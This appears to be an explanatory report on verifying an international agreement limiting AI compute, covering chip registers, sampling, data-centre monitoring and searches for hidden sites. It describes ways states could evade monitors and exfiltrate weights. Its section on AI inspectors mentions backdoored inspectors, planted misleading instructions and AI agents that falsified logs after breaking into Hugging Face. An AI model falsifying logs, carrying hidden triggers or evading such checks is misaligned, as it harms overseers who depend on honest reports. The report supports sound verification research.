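Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and press reports, which pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate channels. Epoch assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, discounted doubtful cases and arrived at a median of about 530,000. The second method, which estimated the number of sellers inside China and the volume each handled, gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but they draw partly on the same cases, and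 the first depends heavily on the assumed rate of detection.

Other estimates vary widely. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but says the number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, though SemiAnalysis has not published its own count. Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson puts diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one per cent, which excludes any smuggling that investigators have missed.

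Customs records offer a more independent clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Legally sold chips would leave a larger gap in an AI agreement's records than smuggled ones. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions already in use. Epoch AI's public totals are rough because it infers them partly from Nvidia's revenue. In April 2026 it removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5 per cent, from its world total after finding inconsistent data. That correction was larger than its central estimate of all chips smuggled to China, and fifty times the size of State B's hidden cluster.

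Scher and colleagues argue against registering only new chips, even though these will soon far outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They are right about a limit like State B's, since 20,000 H100s could exceed the cap in 145 days however many newer chips existed. They also doubt that voluntary registration would satisfy anyone, because each government would assume that the other was holding some chips back.

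### What random checks can find

Once a register exists, State A can test it without visiting every chip. Suppose that a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector checks n of them at random. The chance of finding all n in place is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

To make P at least 0.95, the inspector needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f).

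If 2 per cent of the chips on a register are missing, 149 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.2 per cent are missing, the same chance takes about 1,500 checks. The size of the register hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 149 checks would do for one million chips or ten million.

This calculation assumes that the inspector can reach each chosen chip before the owner fills the gap, and can tell a chip from a dummy. An inspector who noticed only half the dummies would need 299 checks to detect the same 2 per cent.

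State B never registered its 20,000 chips. Every registered chip is in place, so f is zero, and P remains zero even if State A checks the whole million. If State B had instead taken the 20,000 from the million registered chips, 2 per cent of those would be missing and 149 checks would probably expose it.

State A can detect such chips from the records only by comparing totals. It would add the chips that State B has made and imported, then subtract those it has exported, destroyed and registered. Any chips left over need an explanation. A surplus of 20,000 should stand out if the records are accurate to within 1 per cent, or about 10,000 chips, but it could be a bookkeeping error if they are accurate only to within 5 per cent.

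### Plutonium, missiles and chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has done this kind of accounting for decades. Its inspectors take the amount of material a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because some material sticks in pipes and no measurement is perfect.

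The agency judges how much material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A large plant can lose track of more than that without any cheating. In 2003 Japan reported that, after a quarter of a century, its Tokai reprocessing plant had about 206 kilograms less plutonium than its books indicated, or some 25 significant quantities. Officials later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and to overestimates of how much plutonium had entered the plant.

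Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, each of which can carry a built-in identifier. Negotiators could define a significant quantity of chips as the number that could complete a banned run between full stocktakings. With the illustrative figures for State B, about 7,900 chips would reach the cap in a year. That is 0.8 per cent of the chips on its register. If that many were missing, about 380 random checks would probably reveal it.

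New START combined a register of weapons with sample inspections. Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they notified each other of changes in between. Most of these items had individual identifying numbers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Ten inspections were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The other eight were for sites with only non-deployed equipment, and could include checks that the other side had eliminated what it said it had.

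The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and the data exchanges ended, three years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The last figures each side received still had some value, because missiles stay in service for decades. A chip register would go out of date much sooner, because owners replace chips every few years and Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months.

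AI chips are also far more numerous than the weapons New START limited. The treaty allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, while Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. The treaty's weapons belonged to two armed forces, whereas AI chips belong to companies that rent them to hospitals, banks and other customers. Eighteen visits a year would be too few, and making every sale wait for an inspector would be expensive for people who have nothing to do with frontier training.

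The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold has also stood for decades, but the dangerous number of chips would keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability drops to a third each year. If the parties lowered their cap to match, the dangerous number would fall from 7,900 chips to about 2,600 after one year and 900 after two. State A would then need about 3,400 random checks to do what 380 had done before.

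## Checking declared data centres without exposing secrets

An accurate register would show State A where State B keeps its million declared chips, but not what the chips are computing. To find out, State A needs some information from inside data centres that hold the weights of State B's best models, the code that trained them, customers' data and perhaps military software. State B will refuse any check that exposes these to a rival. The check therefore has to show whether State B followed the rule and reveal as little else as possible.

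### The cost of being inspected

Rival states could save a great deal of money by agreeing to arm less, but such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this to the need for monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's forces to show that it is complying, but not so much that its security suffers. Sometimes the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state is more than the host can safely give. The two states then cannot reach an agreement, even if both would gain from restraint.

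After the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq therefore had a good reason to keep inspectors away from sensitive sites, even though it had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier.

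Inspections are riskier for AI than for missiles in one respect, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. An inspector at a missile base may learn where to aim an attack, but can't take a missile.

War on the Rocks argues that better software for analysing records would find more violations, but would also let the inspecting state infer more information that it has no right to know. Electricity readings meant to reveal hidden training, for example, might also show State A when State B's military analysts were unusually busy.

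Politics can change how much exposure a state will accept. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Meanwhile, engineers are looking for checks that give more assurance for the same exposure.

### Six layers of evidence

At a known site, inspectors have to confirm that the host described its declared work accurately, that the work followed the rules, and that no other work took place. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of evidence for this, and think each could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it. They focus on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

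Security features inside the chip give inspectors the closest view of its work. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets it run a program in a protected part of its memory and sign a statement of which program ran. A chip with both could keep a log that inspectors can rely on, if they trust its designer and manufacturer. A skilled host might extract the signing key or tamper with the chip during manufacture. MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* says that such a change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Inspectors can depend less on the chip by monitoring it from outside.

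Network taps copy the data that travel along a cable, either between chips or between a group of chips and the outside world. Inspectors look for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. They have to trust the tap and be sure the host has no other way to send data. A host could try to run forbidden work behind the tap and disguise the results as ordinary traffic, but the work would still use electricity.

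Power meters and other analog sensors can cover this gap because they show how hard the chips are working. Inspectors re-run some of the declared work on secure hardware to learn how much power it should have taken, then look for electricity use that this work does not explain. A host could claim that its permitted work was inefficient and use the extra power for a banned run. In the illustrative case, State B needs only 2 per cent of its declared chips' time over 145 days for such a run, so a 5 per cent error in State A's estimate could hide two of them. Baker and colleagues list modelling a cluster's best possible efficiency as an unsolved problem. The engineers who run the cluster would know whether any inefficiency was deliberate.

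Whistleblower programmes give those engineers a way to report it. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public programmes, so that an employee can report a violation without publishing the employer's secrets. These programmes depend on somebody being willing to speak and safe enough to do so. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If ten people know, it is about 10 per cent. A host would therefore tell as few people as possible. It could also frighten all of them at once, so their chances of reporting may not be independent.

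Inspectors can also interview staff separately and compare their accounts, which allows them to question people who would never come forward on their own. A host could coach staff on their answers or offer only employees who knew nothing. Inspectors would do better to choose whom to interview and compare the answers with readings from the taps and meters. Baker and colleagues mention that lie detection may improve, but warn that states could abuse it.

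The last layer, national intelligence, doesn't need the host's permission. A state can intercept messages, break into networks or recruit an informer, and it has to trust only its own agencies. But the host can respond with counter-intelligence and false leads. Other governments also can't easily check an intelligence agency's claims, whereas both sides hold the records from taps and meters, and a third party could examine them.

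Some of these layers could fail for the same reason. Taps and meters both rely on guards to stop the host from adding a cable or bypassing a sensor. Whistleblowing and interviews could both fail in a country where employees fear the police. State A should therefore be cautious about treating the six layers as six separate chances to catch State B.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Several of these layers depend on recomputation, which means running a declared computation again and comparing the results. State A can't repeat everything, because it would need about as many chips as State B. State A can check a random sample instead, but this works only if State B must commit to its records before it knows which ones State A will choose.

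This is possible with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. If State B gives State A the hash of a record today, State A can't read the record, but State B can't alter it tomorrow without being found out.

Cankaya's system would use hashes as follows:

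1. A network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and calculates a hash for each batch of data. Only the hashes go to State A.
2. State B keeps the original data and a list of what it claims each batch was, such as the answer to a customer's question.
3. Later, State A picks some of the hashes at random.
4. State B puts the matching data, the model and its settings into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers recalculate the hashes, to confirm that State B has not changed the data.
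5. The computers give the recorded input to the declared model and compare its output with the recorded one.
6. They check whether the work was allowed and release a very short verdict to both states.

If State B can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the hashes match but the new output differs from the recorded one, State B may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

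The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 random challenges give State A a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that has falsified one record in a thousand. If State B falsified 2 per cent of its records to pass off its banned run as permitted work, 149 challenges would probably expose it. But training may send little data into or out of a cluster, so a run that used 2 per cent of the chips' time might account for far less than 2 per cent of the records. State A would therefore have to select its samples by chip time.

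State B might also leave the run out of its records. Recomputation can't test undeclared work, so State A would depend on meters, staff and intelligence.

### From training transcripts to network taps

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed an early version of this scheme in 2023 for checking training. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector who retrieved a snapshot would ask the developer for the matching transcript, then re-run a short stretch of the training to see whether the earlier weights turned into the later ones. A snapshot that matched no transcript would suggest an undeclared run. Shavit also wanted states to monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could collect a large number of chips that took no snapshots.

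Checking only the finished model would be simpler, but *OVIG* (2026) points out that this can't show whether the developer followed the declared process. Two quite different training runs may produce models that behave alike.

An honest re-run on another type of chip may give a slightly different result, because computers round off long decimals and the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) requires an exact match for stored data but allows a small error in recalculated numbers. For training, *OVIG* compares the adjustments that each run makes to the weights, and similarly accepts differences that hardware alone could have caused.

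A cheater can hide something inside whatever error the inspectors allow, so it would be safer to remove the differences in results. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference can already give identical results on the same hardware with the same software and settings, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software intended to do this at scale with little loss of speed. State B would have to record these settings for every job.

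### What nuclear inspectors learned at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to stop making the SS-20 but could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The same plant in Votkinsk, Russia, assembled both missiles.

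From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gate. They measured vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20. An X-ray machine scanned an agreed part of each missile in its canister, and the inspectors could look inside up to eight canisters a year. They had no right to enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a plant in Utah. In 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to use the X-ray machine and sent some missiles out unscanned before the two sides settled the matter.

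A network tap at the edge of a cluster follows the same principle, since it monitors the data going in and out without inspecting the work inside. But a model's weights are easier to smuggle out than a missile, which needs a railway wagon, because they fit on a device small enough to carry in a pocket. Guards would have to control everyone who entered the data centre and every device they carried, as well as the cables.

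Warhead inspection raised a problem closer to that of AI. The best proof that a container holds a real warhead is a detailed measurement of its radiation, but this would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Since the 1990s, American, Russian, British, Norwegian and other scientists have worked on information barriers, which are meant to check the radiation without showing anyone the measurement. A detector measures the radiation, a computer compares it with agreed values, and a green or red light shows whether they match.

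Both sides have to trust the information barrier, but the host fears that it will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. Researchers at Princeton built one around a processor from the 1970s, reasoning that nobody at the time would have thought to rig it for warhead inspections. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead. Cankaya concludes from three decades of this work that rivals can't build electronics that both trust, except for extremely simple chips.

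An information barrier for AI would need far more complicated electronics, because it would have to run large models and accept new software as the rules changed. Cankaya proposes avoiding shared chips. State A, State B and a third party would each supply a computer for the isolated room, and a verdict would leave only if all three agreed. Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts. A fibre splitter, for example, is little more than strands of fused glass that send the same light in two directions, and either side can examine it under a microscope. State B would use splitters to see exactly what State A received.

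The three computers would be too small to re-run a frontier model, so they would pass the work to ordinary AI chips. Each computer would send its chips the recorded input but not the output State B had claimed, so chips that had been tampered with could not fake a match.

State A could still rig its computer to disagree with the others, and the missing verdict would then reveal a single yes-or-no fact about State B's data. Cankaya therefore suggests an agreed limit on faults, beyond which State B could demand an investigation.

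### Limiting the links between chips

A cruder method avoids most of this machinery. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to everything outside it. The slow connection would be enough for inference, because questions and answers are small, but not for a large training run, in which the groups must keep exchanging gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights.

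An illustrative sum shows the difference. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token carries about 17 bits of information. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, a group of 128 needs to send

128 × 2,000 × 17 ≈ 4.4 million bits per second.

The gradients for a model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 1.6 × 10^12 bits. Sending them once at this speed would take more than four days, and a training run may need to send them many thousands of times.

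One group of chips could train alone, but at the speed assumed for State B's chips it would take about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. To be confident of this, inspectors would only need to check the cables and keep watch on the chips, without seeing any code or data. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

The limit has to be tight. Online services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and a connection fast enough to carry that formatting could send the same gradients in a little over an hour. Developers are also finding ways to train groups of chips separately for long periods and exchange compressed updates, so states would have to tighten the limit as these methods improved.

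The right group size also depends on the training cap. Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a group of 128 chips could complete a banned run in just over seven months. The method doesn't suit data centres that do permitted training, but State B could put all its training in a few closely watched buildings and limit the links everywhere else. Inspectors would then have far fewer computations to re-run.

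### What the prototypes can detect

Researchers have begun to test parts of these systems, mostly in simulations or on small models. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm in a building's electricity meter readings. In simulated data, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisclosed training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

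They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked, varying the amount of work in each cycle by an extreme amount. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false alarm in one run out of a thousand. In small training runs, the disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. If the same were true of State B's run, it would need roughly 4 to 7 per cent of its declared chips' time instead of 2 per cent, and State A's accounts would be more likely to show the gap.

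Measurements closer to the chip are hard to interpret. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that learns the usual pattern of the current feeding a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, and raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so an alarm can't show which of them is running. A new kind of honest work set off the alarm almost continuously. When the examples the monitor learned from included enough training, it no longer raised an alarm for that kind of training, so State A would have to verify the examples before it could trust the monitor.

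Re-running inference to check it is already fairly practical. A computer can process a finished answer three to ten times faster than it could write one, so checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, using models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They wanted to stop a thief from smuggling out a model by hiding its weights in ordinary answers (steganography). For their largest model, checking the answers slowed such a theft by a factor of more than 200. Mathematically proving that a model produced an answer correctly is much slower, and can take hundreds or thousands of seconds for each token.

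A slower leak may still be fast enough for a state. For a service that sends out about a terabyte of data a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing one terabyte, roughly the size of a large model, would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same method to a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity and find that it could leak a model of that size in under three days. The second estimate is shorter because the cluster produces vastly more text, in which each token can hide about a tenth of a bit.

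Small secrets are even harder to contain. The test in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) can check every answer as it leaves and keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. Some very slow leaks went undetected for at least 250 answers. The test could make stealing a whole model impractical, but a password or the result of a secret experiment might get through.

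Inspectors could also interrupt a hidden run by making the host overwrite the chips' memory with random data and prove that nothing else remains. Disks make this method slow. A full wipe of a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips takes about 24 hours, according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo. Leaving out the disks would cut this to an estimated 43 minutes, so a daily wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the server's time. Inspectors would then have to disconnect or examine the disks, because State B could keep its half-trained model on them.

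### AI systems as inspectors

Checking some rules requires judgement. A computer can confirm that a model gave a certain answer, but deciding whether that answer helped someone build a weapon requires understanding it. People could not read millions of records, and State B would not want them to. Cankaya would have AI inspectors read the records in the isolated room. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system, trusted by both sides, that would test a state's model and report only the result, though they say this would require favourable developments in AI.

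AI inspectors are attractive because their memory can be erased. An engineer from State A who reads State B's training code will remember some of it afterwards. An AI system could read the same code, answer a yes-or-no question about it, and have its memory wiped before it leaves the site.

That trust would be hard to establish. The state that trained the inspector might have taught it to approve any file containing a secret phrase, and nobody has a dependable way to find such a trigger by examining the weights. State B could also plant instructions in its records to mislead the inspector. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs without anyone telling them to, which counts against letting similar systems judge compliance with a treaty.

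Each side could supply its own AI inspector and accept a verdict only when both inspectors agreed. This would help against a hidden trigger, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. An inspector may also need to be nearly as capable as the systems it examines, and the agreement might restrict models that capable. For now, AI inspectors seem best suited to sorting records inside the isolated room and flagging some for closer review. Simpler methods could then check the flagged records, along with a random sample of those the inspectors passed.

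### How soon the checks could be ready

Harack and colleagues, the Oxford group, give the most encouraging estimate, allowing a few years for data-centre rules. Scher and Thiergart were less hopeful about most methods, but thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be used with relatively little preparation.

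These estimates are compatible, because the Oxford figure assumes an effort that no government has yet made. Progress is likely to come first where companies want the technology for themselves. According to the report of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, current methods can probably prove which version of a model is running. Such proof would let a customer or auditor confirm that a company was using the model that evaluators had tested. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to that model.

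Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their network tap but not built it. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Specialised hardware should close much of that gap, since others have built similar equipment for fast links. Nobody has tested the complete design against a skilled attacker.

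An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on guards, interviews and visible limits on cables, and add recomputation as it matured. Network taps would suit an early trial because engineers can add them to any AI data centre, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Two rivals could pilot the taps before agreeing on any limits, and let their own specialists try to defeat them while a failure would do little harm.

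## Searching for undeclared data centres

State A can't use taps and meters on State B's 20,000 undeclared chips until it knows which building they are in. To find that out, it has to search a whole country, mostly without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods that could reveal a forbidden data centre or training run, groups them by the access each one needs, and suggests how a state might evade them.

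| Access needed | Method | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None (national technical means) | Satellite and aerial images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| None | Whistleblowers | Keep the project small and secret |
| None | Energy monitoring | Put the data centre in a power plant |
| None | Customs records | Make the chips at home, or use older ones |
| None | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
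| The suspected state's permission | Data centre inspections | Hide hardware, falsify logs |
| The suspected state's permission | Chip factory inspections | Hide some of the production capacity |
| The suspected state's permission | AI developer inspections | Move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Rules on chip design | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip or fake its location |
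| Rules on chip design | Automatic reports from chips | Alter the chip's built-in software, or spread the training out |

Inspections and chip design rules mostly cover places and chips that State A already knows about. To find an unknown site, State A has to begin with its own satellites, spies and informants.

### How visible 28 megawatts would be

In the illustrative case, each hidden chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site therefore draws

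20,000 × 1.4 kW = 28,000 kW, or 28 megawatts (MW).

This is small for a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 MW, nearly 34 times as much. It is also unremarkable for an industrial site. A large aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, and 137 American cryptocurrency mines average 75 MW each, according to official figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

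Cooling equipment is a better clue to an undeclared data centre than the amount of power it uses. A 10 MW data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several is unusual. Cooling equipment doesn't help identify a 1 MW data centre, because its chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel. An even smaller installation of a hundred chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

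Satellites can also detect a site during construction. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution images to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs, then counts cooling units and fans in sharper images to estimate the site's capacity. Thermal images can show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu claims a resolution of 3.5 metres by day or night and plans up to 20 passes a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. But thermal images don't show what is producing the heat, so State B could hide its chips in a factory that was already hot.

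Electricity records might expose such a factory, because most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a training run draws a lot around the clock. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. State A would also have to steal the records or persuade State B to share them. State B could also generate its own power. xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start up Colossus 2, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses turbine permits to study such sites. A secret government project would not publish its permits, though it would still need fuel.

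### Underground, underwater or in several buildings

Building a data centre underground hides the chips but not the excavation, and the site must still release its heat. If the data centre were underwater, the sea would absorb that heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that thermal images would probably miss a working underwater capsule unless the water was shallow and calm.

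Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, State B's 20,000 chips would suffer about 1,400 in 145 days. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector and cleaning it, which they can't do in a sealed capsule, so State B would need many spare chips and links. It would also need a ship able to lay power cables, and Teague and colleagues think the world may have only 20 to 30 such ships. They consider a disguised or underground site on land more likely.

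State B could instead divide the chips among several buildings. Four sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7 MW apiece and look much more ordinary. The cost is that they would have to exchange gradients over long distances. Over a line that carries 25 gigabits per second, sending the 1.6 × 10^12 bits of gradients for a model with 100 billion weights takes

1.6 × 10^12 ÷ (2.5 × 10^10) = 64 seconds.

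If the chips computed for 10 seconds and then waited 64 seconds for each exchange, the run would take almost three years instead of 145 days. If they computed for 1,000 seconds between exchanges, the waiting would add only about nine days. But when chips work apart for longer, the model tends to learn less from the same amount of computation. Nobody has shown that decentralised training works at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post, puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. A state with its own fibre lines could probably do better than the volunteers and small companies that have tried so far.

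Splitting also gives State A more sites to find. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the single large site. If its chances of finding each of four small ones are independent, splitting lowers the risk that it finds at least one only if each chance is below about 16 per cent, because 1 − 0.84^4 is roughly 0.5. State A could also follow the cables from one site to the next. But a small site is easier to explain away. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that if each group of chips is below the reporting threshold, an evader whose site is found can deny doing anything forbidden.

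### Purchases, people and messages

A data centre needs transformers, chillers, generators and network switches as well as chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records of this equipment could reveal a hidden site. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes how nuclear smugglers use front companies and forged documents but still leave traces in public trade data. State B would leave fewer traces if it bought from its own manufacturers, and a large industrial country could buy nearly everything at home except perhaps the chips. A chiller ordered for a secret data centre also looks the same on paper as one ordered for a hospital.

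The publications and movements of specialists may also help reveal a hidden data centre. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. State A could likewise watch for AI researchers who stop publishing or move to a town with no known laboratory. In response, State B could have them keep publishing minor results, or let them run the hidden chips remotely from their usual offices.

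In that case, State A can use the messages between the office and the site as evidence. Even if it can't decrypt them, heavy traffic between a known laboratory and an anonymous warehouse would be suspicious. But State A first has to get access to the right cable, and a private fibre line makes that difficult.

Intercepted messages matter even more if the chips are switched off. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a US National Academies assessment, judged that national technical means would probably have a low chance of finding a secret store of nuclear warheads, because warheads give few outward signs and a state can move them in ordinary vans. Intercepted communications were one of the few ways they might be found. Chips in a warehouse are just as inconspicuous. They become easier to find once State B turns them on, but by then the breakout has begun.

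Someone who works at the site could tell State A where it is. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information leads to. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million between them. Money may not be enough when the employer is a government. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An agreement could offer informants asylum as well as a reward, but State B would still control its borders and telephones.

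Wasil and colleagues therefore also suggest regular interviews. To look for hidden sites, inspectors could ask many chip engineers where they had worked over the past year and follow up any gaps. The host country can still intimidate the engineers. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to bring their families out of Iraq. The inspectors held no interviews abroad before the war in 2003, and many of the scientists would talk only with a witness or a tape recorder in the room.

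### Published estimates of detection

Nobody appears to have published a tested probability of finding a deliberately hidden AI data centre. The closest result comes from AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW).

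That result looks encouraging for a 28 MW site, but it is little evidence that the program would find one that State B has disguised. A perfect score on a small sample can also be luck. A program that misses one site in ten would still find all 30 sites in a sample about 4 per cent of the time. False alarms are another problem, because if the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 50,000 industrial buildings, State A would have 500 innocent buildings to investigate.

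Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes State B's hidden stock. They also use production figures to set a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, or fifty times State B's hidden stock.

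The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could divert chips amounting to between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China prepares competently for a year before an agreement and that the United States carries out its countermeasures well. The group gives this range an 80 per cent chance of being right, but says that its members' intuitions differed and that it remains very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more hopeful estimate from the same work, that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips through large data centres and customer records.

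State B's 20,000 chips are about 0.1 per cent of the 20.2 million, at the bottom of the AI Futures range. If that estimate is roughly right, a competent state could probably collect 20,000 chips without leaving clear proof. It would still have to power and cool them for 145 days, which the estimate does not cover. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding undeclared data centres than public research suggests, but IFP, an American think tank, still recommends that agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help.

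### Iraq, the Soviet Union and Iran

Past weapons programmes show how well searches work when a government is determined to hide something. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha. From the early 1980s, Iraq also secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. It built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya without a security fence and powered it through buried cables. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for.

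Western intelligence agencies had suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but for almost a decade they missed the size of the effort and its main method of enriching uranium. Iraq's defeat exposed both, because the Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and a defector described the enrichment equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

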